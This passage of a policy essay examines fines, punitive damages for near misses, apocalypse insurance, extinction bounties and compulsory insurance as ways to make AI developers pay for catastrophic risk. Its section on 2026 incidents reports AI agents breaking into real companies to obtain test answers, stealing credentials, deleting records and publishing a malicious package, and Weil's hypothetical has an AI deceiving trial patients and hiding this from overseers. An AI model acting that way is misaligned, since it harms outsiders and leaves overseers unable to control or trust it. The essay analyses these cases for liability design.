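Once the court has corrected the odds, it can choose between a certain fine of $20 billion and a 4% chance that Dogwood loses everything. Both cost Dogwood $20 billion on average, so they deter equally well if its owners are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average loss.

Risk-averse owners would fear the draw more, and owners who enjoy risk would fear it less. For example, if the value owners put on their wealth grows with its square root, so that each extra billion means less to them than the last, the 4% draw is as bad for them as a guaranteed fine of about $39 billion. If that value grows with the square of their wealth, the draw is only as bad as a guaranteed fine of about $10 billion.

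Menegatti (2023) derives the general result that more variable punishments deter risk-averse offenders more and risk-loving offenders less. He also finds that variability makes harsher punishment more effective if offenders are "prudent" and less effective if they are imprudent. In economics, being prudent means roughly that people save more when their future is uncertain.

It therefore matters how the people who run AI companies feel about risk. Becker noted that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. In his model that is true only of offenders who like risk, and early studies of seven American felonies also suggested that certainty deters better. A lottery might then be a poor way to deter burglars. Shareholders who own small pieces of hundreds of companies are probably close to risk-neutral about any one of them. An executive whose job,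 savings and reputation all depend on Dogwood would probably fear the lottery, but a founder who has already bet everything on building the technology first might not.

There is also a psychological case against lotteries. People who face a loss often prefer to gamble. Many would rather take a 25% chance of losing $20 than lose $5 for certain. Alon Harel, one of Harcourt's critics, drew on this sort of finding in an earlier paper with Uzi Segal, *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics* (1999). They argue that criminals would like uncertain sentences and a known chance of conviction. The law usually makes sentences predictable and detection unpredictable, which they think deters better because criminals dislike it.

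Harel then helped run an experiment that contradicted half of this. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, gave 44 students in Jerusalem 40 shekels each, then worth about $8. In each of 27 rounds, a student could either keep that sum or take another 30 shekels and risk a fine. At the end, the experimenters picked two rounds at random and settled them with real money, using a coin and a ten-sided die.

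Some rounds had a fixed fine, such as 60 shekels. In others, a coin toss decided between two fines with the same average, such as 50 and 70. In a third kind, the students knew the two possible fines but not the odds. The chance of getting caught varied in the same three ways. Taking the extra money always paid more on average.

When the students knew their chance of getting caught, they took the money in 75 of 132 choices under a fixed fine, 53 when the fine depended on a coin toss, and 49 when they didn't know the odds for the fine. Uncertainty about detection also deterred them. Under a fixed fine, they took the money 60 times when a coin toss decided between two chances of getting caught, and 52 times when they didn't know which chance was more likely. When they didn't know the odds for either the fine or detection, they took it 31 times.

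Baker and colleagues suggest that the students saw the fine as making the extra money less attractive, not as a separate loss, and people tend to be cautious about gains. A developer deciding whether to deploy a profitable model may think similarly. But the experiment involved small sums, and Baker and colleagues warn that attitudes to small risks may not carry over to large ones. A coin toss between two similar fines is also very different from a 4% chance of losing a $500 billion company. The results cast doubt on Harel and Segal's prediction about uncertain sentences, but they give little reason to expect a licence lottery to outperform a fine.

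The finding about detection may be more useful, because a regulator could inspect AI companies at random and keep the odds secret while leaving the penalties fixed. Baker and colleagues observe that people resent getting a harsher sentence than someone who did the same thing, but don't much mind having had a higher chance of getting caught. Random inspections would therefore deter companies through uncertainty without the unfairness that troubled Lewis's critics.

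### Whether a modest fault can justify an enormous penalty

Dogwood's $20 billion charge depends mainly on how powerful its system is, and its managers may have been only slightly careless. Retributivists hold that nobody should be punished more than their culpability warrants, so they might well object to making Dogwood pay for the whole expected harm.

In *The Doomsday Machine*, the legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander argues that severe penalties can be fair even for minor wrongs. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime, reads the criminal's mind, and disintegrates anyone who knowingly breaks the law without an excuse, even by parking too long. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it.

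Death for overparking sounds grossly excessive, but Alexander struggles to find a morally important difference between a satellite that kills people for it and a homeowner who hides valuables from a burglar with a weak heart. In his example, the burglar phones to say that he is coming that night, warns that searching for the valuables might kill him, and asks the homeowner to leave them in plain sight. The homeowner hides them on the top shelf of a closet and comes home to find the burglar dead on the floor. Alexander expects most people to agree that the homeowner did nothing wrong.

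He concludes that preventing crime is separate from giving people what they deserve, and that proportionality limits only the second. A severe preventive penalty can be fair if the offender had no right to do what he did and had adequate notice of the penalty, because he then took a fair gamble and lost.

On this view, Dogwood could hardly complain about a charge that the government announced in advance. However, Alexander is less sure about punishing negligent people, because they don't realise they are doing anything that triggers a penalty. An honestly overconfident developer is in much the same position, so the rule would give him fair notice only if it named something he couldn't overlook, such as deploying a certain kind of model without a particular safeguard.

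Alexander also sees a difficulty with penalties that aren't automatic. Suppose a castle owner comes home and finds crocodiles attacking a trespasser who ignored the warning signs at the moat, and he could call them off with a whistle. Alexander leaves open whether the owner has to blow it, but surely he does. A judge who can stop a ruinous penalty at the last moment is in a similar position, so she can't justify the penalty just by saying that the offender knew the rules.

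The philosopher Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, thinks that warning people of a harm doesn't justify inflicting it and that the harm needs an independent justification. If a man warns you that he will assault you for saying anything he believes is false, he still may not assault you, even though you could have kept quiet. Nor may a society cut off thieves' hands just because it warned them. This seems right, and the burglar's death doesn't refute it, because you were entitled to keep your valuables on the top shelf anyway, while the state isn't already entitled to kill people who overpark.

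A charge equal to expected harm has an independent justification. Without it, Dogwood keeps the profits while other people bear a risk that costs them $20 billion on average. Tort law already makes people pay sums out of proportion to their blame. A driver who glances at her phone for a second may owe millions, because damages reflect what the victim lost. A charge for risk can be fair on the same grounds if it is only a price for endangering people and doesn't label the company a criminal. Prison can't be defended as a price, so Goldman's objection applies to it in full. Dogwood could therefore owe a large sum for its managers' honest mistake, even though the managers don't deserve prison.

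Price and punishment are harder to separate in punitive damages. In *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, Diamond (1997) finds that a court aiming both to punish and to deter should sometimes award an amount between those that would be best for each aim alone. In other situations, the best amount is higher or lower than both.

American law increasingly favours retribution as the aim of punitive damages. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey, 2013) reports that the US Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a reason for awarding them, although state courts and legislatures still have some freedom to pursue it. If a jury awarded $20 billion against a slightly careless Dogwood to match the expected harm, a higher court would probably reduce the award. If a legislature instead set a charge by statute, as the price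 of the risk, the charge would be more likely to last.

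## Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil thinks American courts should allow punitive awards of the kind that a higher court would probably reduce in Dogwood's case. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company should pay for both the harm and the risk of catastrophe. Nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself, so the court would charge the company for the risk while it is solvent and its victims are alive to sue.

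Weil's standard example is a clinical trial. An AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug and can't find enough of them honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants become seriously ill and sue, each having suffered $100,000 of harm. The company can easily pay the $10 million in compensation. But a system that deceives its overseers to fill a drug trial might have deceived them about something much worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the company owes another $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

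That is a huge windfall for the participants, and Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would have little effect on deterrence, which depends on what the company pays.

The court also has to decide which risks are uninsurable, since ordinary compensation can deal with the rest. Gabriel Weil said in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*) that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let companies prove that they can buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

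Under this scheme, a company can still be sued only if it harms someone. If Birch's worm did no damage when it crashed, nobody could sue, but if it ruined a $2,000 server, the owner could, and Birch might owe $2 billion for the danger to everyone else. Whether a reckless company pays therefore still depends on luck, much as it does in Lewis's lottery.

### The formula

One system may injure many people in different ways, and some of those injuries have more to do with a possible catastrophe than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, S:

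S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share.

EP is an elasticity that measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the company takes precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable injuries.

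Suppose a company called Elm deploys an office agent that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe, so N is $2 billion. The agent breaks into a clinic's computers to get a file it wants, which costs the clinic $10 million. It also sends out wrong bills that cost other businesses $30 million. Precautions that halved the break-ins would halve the risk of catastrophe, but precautions that halved the billing errors would cut it by only 10%. If the average gives more weight to larger injuries, as it must for the awards to add up to N, then EA is

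(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.4.

The clinic's punitive award is then

$2 billion × (10/40) × (1/0.4) = $1.25 billion.

| Victim | Compensation | Elasticity | Punitive award without the elasticity weight | Punitive award with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | $10 million | 1 | $500 million | $1.25 billion |
| Overbilled businesses | $30 million | 0.2 | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

The weight gives Elm a stronger reason to stop its agent from breaking into computers than to check its invoices. But the weight only divides N among the victims. If the agent had done nothing worse than send wrong bills, EP and EA would be equal, and the overbilled businesses would collect the full $2 billion for a risk that has little to do with billing. Weil seems to want a further condition, writing in an online comment that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective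 precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

The award also depends on how the jury measures CT. Suppose that when Elm deployed the agent, there was only a 10% chance that any of these injuries would happen. A $2 billion award would then cost Elm $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil defines CT as an expected amount, so strictly the jury should enter $4 million instead of $40 million, which raises the total award to $20 billion. But he also says that estimating CT means measuring the harm the system has actually done, and a jury that followed this advice would award only $2 billion. The right figure for deterrence is $20 billion, for the same reason that Polinsky and Shavell multiply damages when a company might escape liability, but a judge would be much less likely to uphold it.

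### What US law would have to change

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks victims could seldom prove either in an AI case. He would allow the awards for ordinary negligence, and even under strict liability. State courts could make this change, but he would prefer that legislatures do it, because courts have to wait for a case before they can announce a rule, and until then the rule deters only companies that expect it.

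The harder limits come from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award 145 times the compensation, and said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. For Elm's clinic it is 125 to 1, or 1,250 to 1 if the jury corrects for the 10% chance.

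Weil acknowledges that courts dislike punitive damages that are many times the compensatory damages, but says some precedents support them. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's fraud could have cost the victim far more. The main opinion borrowed an example very close to Weil's idea of a near miss, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award $10 in compensation and thousands in punitive damages.

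However, in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. It added that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Elm's agent might have done a few million dollars more damage to the clinic, but nearly all of N is harm to people outside the lawsuit. This looks like a worse problem for Weil than the ratio, because a legislature can drop the recklessness requirement but can't change what due process requires. A state might avoid the problem by suing for civil penalties on behalf of the whole public, but those would be closer to a fine.

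Cristian Trout, who would rather make the government an insurer of AI developers, objects that Weil's doctrine is unprecedented. Lawyers have long justified punitive damages by arguing that compensation alone deters too little, so the doctrine's purpose isn't new. The case of the gunman and the broken glasses shows that judges can also accept the basic idea of punishing a near miss. But Trout seems right that it is a large step from punishing a defendant for one plaintiff's narrow escape to punishing it for everyone's.

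### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing to a test case so far. IBTimes UK reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They were looking for the answers to a test OpenAI was scoring them on. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) cites reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

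Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had done similar things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. Each began as an exercise in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside contractor had misconfigured the test environment.

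- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then stole and used.
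- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

Google disclosed a similar incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

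The known harm was modest. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials and had to pay for a clean-up, and the companies that Claude attacked had similar losses. Such victims have little reason to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he wouldn't for the time being, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did sue OpenAI in September. But it wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* describes its claimed harm as the staff time it spent educating regulators and the public. Neither case gives a jury an obvious injury on which to base a billion-dollar award. Weil's scheme might give victims more reason to sue by greatly increasing what they could win.

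The larger risk that the incidents revealed is harder to determine. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (2026) that the same escape could have hit critical infrastructure. He concedes that the risk may have been small, because the models' only goal was apparently to get the test answers. But he adds that this narrow goal was "the only barrier that held" once OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards and they had escaped.

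A jury would find Anthropic's reruns of the incidents useful. Its researchers restarted the models partway through, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but in most of the reruns it carried on. So the victims of that incident seem to have been lucky, which a plaintiff under Weil's rule would need to show. But the reruns don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, working together or hiding what they did.

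Under current law, a claim for punitive damages against Anthropic would probably fail. Anthropic says its models showed "recklessness", but a court would ask whether the company's managers were reckless. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor the contractor knew about the open connection. Anthropic and OpenAI both deliberately ran their models without the usual safeguards against hacking, but Weil isn't sure this was unreasonable in OpenAI's case, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less restricted model.

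Later defendants will have weaker excuses. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that it shouldn't be so hard to prove that a company could have foreseen such an attack "now that it's begun to happen". A California law, which took effect in January according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), also bars a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps a victim connect the harm to the company, but doesn't prove that anyone was reckless.

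Suppose a legislature adopts Weil's proposal and the victims of Mythos 5's package prove $2 million in losses. Their expert testifies that the test had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, perhaps by spreading malicious code through software that banks and hospitals use. N would then be $100 million. Anthropic's expert puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, which would make N $100,000. The punitive award could therefore be 50 times the compensation or a twentieth of it.

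The jurors would also have to choose which precaution to consider. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the contractor had kept the test environments off the internet. Checking the connection was presumably the cheapest precaution, but it would do little to stop a model that can break out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's did. Training Claude to behave better would reduce both dangers. If jurors applying Weil's condition considered only the most cost-effective precaution, Anthropic might owe very little in punitive damages, even though the model's behaviour was more worrying than the contractor's mistake.

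### Warnings that never come

A company that expects no near misses has no reason to fear punitive damages for them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that such damages work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable limit if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only ten times the limit if there are ten.

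If that limit is $10 billion, the largest harm the scheme can cover is $10 trillion in the first case and $100 billion in the second. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and the scheme would need eight million near misses for every extinction. Even with a $1 trillion limit, it would need 80,000. The scheme is much better suited to disasters that kill thousands or perhaps millions of people.

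In 2026, OpenAI alone reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times, which is encouraging only in that it suggests near misses are not rare. But the agents in the known break-ins seem to have been taking shortcuts on an assigned task, and they were easy enough to recognise once someone looked. A more capable system with a hostile goal might behave well until it could succeed, and Weil accepts that such a system might give no warning. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must.

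### Warnings that companies suppress

Companies might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. The formula partly deals with this. Suppose Elm finds a cheap way to halve the chance of break-ins and billing errors, from 10% to 5%, while N stays at $2 billion. CT halves, so the total award doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. Elm gains almost nothing, because its expected punitive damages are still $2 billion.

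Weil notes, as an exception, that a company that eliminates the small harms completely pays no punitive damages. Suppressing them can save a company money well before that point. If Elm is worth $30 billion, it can't pay the $40 billion, so its expected loss falls by $500 million to $1.5 billion without anyone being safer from the catastrophe. Weil calls this a potential "Goodhart problem" (people improving a measure instead of the thing it is supposed to measure) and relies on the elasticity weight to control it. The weight gives companies a reason to work on the more revealing incidents first, but it doesn't help once an award is more than they can pay.

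Hiding incidents would be even cheaper than preventing them. Liability may also discourage companies from investigating risks, as van der Merwe and colleagues feared. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because the public depends on developers to discover those risks. Anthropic found its first three incidents by checking about 141,000 test runs and later searched some 481 million transcripts. Its lawyers might have advised against the later search if every discovery could have cost billions.

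Courts could give companies less reason to hide incidents by multiplying awards only against those that do. Hiding an incident would then be worse for a company than reporting it. Polinsky and Shavell's rule already supports this, because a company that reports itself has little chance of escaping liability and so needs no multiplier. A company could still avoid having anything to report or hide by never looking for incidents.

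### Whether a jury could put a number on it

In an AXRP interview, Weil discussed whether juries could apply such a formula. He expects each side to bring its own experts, and points out that jurors already put a price on pain and suffering without any real method. In his view, jury awards don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't systematically biased. If some are far too high and others far too low, a company planning ahead will still expect to pay about the right amount.

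But the errors may not cancel out. Judges often reduce awards that seem excessive and rarely raise low ones, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Both facts lower the average, while hindsight raises it, as it could for a jury judging Alder.

Weil tries to exclude hindsight by setting N as of the time the company made its decision. Experts, who might use evaluations of the model, could use the incident to choose which disasters to study, but not as evidence that those disasters were more likely. Jurors who have just spent a week hearing how the system broke into a clinic would find that distinction hard to maintain. An award based on their guess would still deter better than a rule that treats N as zero, but companies could reasonably complain that they can't predict the award.

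### Whether negligence law is enough

In 2024, Weil responded to a paper by Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the best basis for AI lawsuits, because AI models do so many kinds of work that a flexible rule suits them, and because negligence takes better account of the benefits they bring to people other than their developers.

Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits someone, courts ask whether she was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether her trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether she needed such a large car. He expects them to ask similarly whether an AI company skipped some standard precaution, not whether it should have built the system at all. Nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so a company could take every standard precaution and still be very dangerous.

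Ramakrishnan's proposed changes to negligence law would partly answer this objection. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Developers would also have a duty to avoid causing some purely economic or emotional injuries. Both changes would help Hugging Face, because its attacker did something that would have been a crime if a human had done it, and its losses were mostly financial.

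Still, Hugging Face would recover only its own losses, and making fault easier to prove does nothing about harms that nobody could pay for. Ramakrishnan himself calls liability on its own inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating their risks. Weil doesn't oppose such regulation, provided that obeying it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

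### Where Weil thinks liability stops

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) names several problems his scheme can't solve. Companies underinvest in safety research because their competitors can use the results for free, and liability for harm doesn't fully correct that. Some causes of harm are too indirect for a lawsuit. If one company publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading company then rushes out a model that hurts people, the victims can't realistically sue the company that published the research. Developers may also move to countries with weaker laws. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials care more about politics than about damages, so the scheme would have little effect if a state took over the leading AI companies.

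In his article on the Hugging Face attack, the latest statement of his proposal, Weil still asks courts to consider punitive damages scaled to the uninsurable risk. He also observes that most AI regulation applies only once a company releases a product, whereas the attack began when OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. He would therefore make companies buy liability insurance when they start using a model internally, and perhaps earlier in its development.

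## Charging for the risk in advance

Liability insurance makes a company pay premiums before anything goes wrong, but it works badly for the risk of extinction. An insurer could very cheaply sell a company cover for destroying the world, since nobody would survive to make a claim. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, instead proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which a company that wants to risk everyone's life would have to pay everyone in advance.

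### Paying the people at risk

Soares thinks of this payment as a trade. Planes that fly over your house have a tiny chance of crashing into it, and you would presumably accept that chance for some small sum. Similarly, an AI developer would pay each person according to how much danger it puts them in. It could borrow against its future profits to pay, but if it still couldn't afford to, it would have to stop. Soares argues that even strict libertarians should support this, because a company that keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves other people with the losses is in effect stealing from them.

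He admits he has no full scheme. He doesn't know how to charge on behalf of people who would never be born, and he doubts the world is organised enough to collect the money. In practice, he wants governments to jointly shut down advanced AI development.

A tax on expected harm would be easier to run, because the company would make one payment to a government instead of billions of payments to individuals. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It should deter just as well, since the company pays the same amount either way. But it is less fair to the people in danger. If the US government collected the tax, someone in Kenya would bear the risk and probably get nothing.

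### Bounties for evidence

A tax collector has to know who is doing something dangerous. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes having bounty hunters detect ordinary crime. Everyone would have to carry insurance covering at least a few million dollars in legal penalties. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, the offender's insurer would pay it, and whoever proved the crime would collect a bounty. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, he sets the fine much as Polinsky and Shavell set damages, by dividing the social harm by the chance of catching the offender. He also adds the cost of enforcement.

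Extinction Bounties, a policy website, applies these "fine-insured bounties" to activities such as training a new frontier AI model or engineering a superbug. A convicted person would pay whoever supplied the evidence, anywhere in the world. The sanction is risk-triggered because the offence doesn't require harm, but the insurance premiums could affect people's behaviour even before an offence.

A short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* illustrates how this could work. A chemist gets a job offer from a biotech company, and her insurer wants a quarter of her salary to cover her there. The insurer has bought documents from an informant suggesting that the company is cutting corners on containment. Other recruits can't get affordable cover either, and within three months the company is bankrupt.

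But at the end of the story, the insurer's staff reportedly sell the documents back to the company's founder in secret, for much more than they paid. An offender may well offer more for silence than a court offers for evidence, and then the public never hears about the danger. Hanson also warns that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can tempt hunters or governments to create crimes. Bounty hunters could help expose secret projects, but they would add little against companies that announce their new models publicly.

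### The price of a chance of extinction

To set a fine, Hanson's formula needs a figure for the harm. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* calculates one from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people will trade for small changes in their risk of death. If each of a million people wants $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they want $10 million for one expected death. The site reports that US agencies use values of about $7 million to $14 million. It settles on $10 million and a world population of 8.2 billion, so the price is

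$10,000,000 × 8,200,000,000 × the probability of extinction.

| Probability of extinction | Price per person | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $82 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $820 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $820 trillion |

A company worth $500 billion, like Dogwood, could not pay for any risk above about 1 in 164,000. Even at $1 million per life, the limit would be about 1 in 16,400, far below the risks that some AI executives talk about. The price leaves out everyone who might live in the future, so Soares would set it higher.

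For nearly any risk worth worrying about, then, the charge amounts to a ban. Extinction Bounties takes this as a reason to charge less. It argues that a $1 million fine would be enough to stop a talented young engineer from building frontier models, since she has other good careers open to her. That is plausible for individuals, but a rich company could pay the fine for each employee and carry on. The site therefore suggests that bounty hunters could file again for each new period, perhaps even daily. With daily filing, a company with 1,000 engineers would owe $365 billion a year, which would deter nearly any company.

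A price may be right even if nobody can pay it. If the people at risk would want $820 trillion to accept a gamble, and the company can offer only a tiny fraction of that, the natural conclusion is that it shouldn't take the gamble. The charge also has an advantage over an outright ban, because it falls as the risk falls. A company that could show its risk was only 1 in 10 million would owe $8.2 billion and could go ahead.

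However, a company may be unable to pay for a project that is still worth doing. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, a risk priced at $8.2 trillion, but would otherwise produce $20 trillion in benefits. The world should take the risk by this arithmetic, but a $500 billion company couldn't pay the $8.2 trillion. Soares's loans would solve the problem only if lenders expected the company to keep enough of the $20 trillion to repay them.

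An unpayable charge also gives a company no reason to make small safety improvements. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save 41 million expected lives but would only lower the charge from $820 trillion to $410 trillion, which the company still couldn't pay. The missing incentive matters a great deal if the company continues the project abroad or in secret, but not if the charge stops it.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

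Compulsory insurance is more realistic for disasters short of human extinction. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) discusses the standard conditions for insurability, including a bound on the largest possible loss, which extinction clearly doesn't meet. But Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks even the largest firms can't buy more than about $20 billion of cover. His *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) surveys the evidence.

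The usual model is nuclear power. In the industry's early years, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers now cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on the rest.

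Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making frontier AI developers liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would copy three features of nuclear liability. It is strict, so victims don't have to prove fault. It is exclusive, so one party bears all of it and insurers don't have to cover a reactor's operator and its suppliers separately for the same accident. It is capped because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Trout would make developers liable rather than operators because developers know more about their models, and because operators have less control as models become more autonomous.

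Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself and require insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. But that could be a good reason to raise the cap, because doing less is the right response if a system is too dangerous even with every known precaution.

### When insurers reduce danger

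Insurance can make people more careless because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer does enough to offset this carelessness, for example by inspecting clients, refusing to cover reckless ones and funding safety research. Pollution insurance seems to have reduced rare disasters such as oil spills, but it sometimes made things worse for small, frequent leaks.

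Nuclear insurers have a good record of estimating accident risk. Their engineers inspect each plant and add surcharges for poor safety. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the estimate in a government-commissioned report was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is encouraging for AI because the insurers had very few accidents to learn from.

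But they had at least thought of a meltdown. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies for free. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing uncertain dangers they have recognised and terrible at pricing ones they haven't. Other institutions didn't foresee September 11 either, but an AI catastrophe could easily be of a kind that nobody has put into a policy.

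Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If a law made thousands of companies buy $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents, insurers would compete for customers, charge too little and wait to see what went wrong. The biggest developers would buy their policies from their own subsidiaries, which have no reason to be strict with their parent company.

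He would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and couldn't buy it from its own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large policies, so he would press the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly, at a higher price.

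A mutual could do some good, because its members would share the cost of safety research that none would pay for alone, and each would want the others to be careful. But the premiums would be far too small to replace a charge on expected harm. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost Dogwood at most $200 million, compared with the $20 billion of expected harm from its system. The insurer would charge nothing for the other $1,998 billion of damage Dogwood might cause, because it would never have to pay for that damage. Trout's best answer is that precautions against a $2 billion disaster may also prevent much larger ones.

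### Governments and rivals as insurers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes a separate proposal for losses that private insurers can't cover. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would compensate the victims of a disaster. Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction, so for that risk the fee is only a tax.

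An agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its probability. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the experts predict, on average, that 15% of them will put the chance of some disaster above 1%, and 30% do. Those 30% earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so each expert expects to do best by telling the truth, as long as most of the others are honest too. A developer would still want to understate the danger to lower its fee, but the agency could ignore the answers from that developer's experts when setting the fee.

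Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own fee could have the same fault, because he recommends basing it on computing power and his sample survey question is about the danger of a model of a given size. Unless the agency also adjusts the fee for each company's precautions, a careful developer and a careless one will pay the same for equally large models.

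*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a common objection to government insurance, that taxpayers bear the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout replies that taxpayers already bear the losses, because no government could refuse to help after a disaster, so it may as well charge companies for that help in advance. This is right in principle, but governments tend to set the charges badly. The American programme for terrorism insurance charges essentially flat fees, and there is evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful.

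Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, its rivals must cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, according to a formula that might include their computing power and AI revenue. The companies would pay only after the harm, but this liability would give them a reason to watch each other beforehand. They might also set up a mutual to share the cost.

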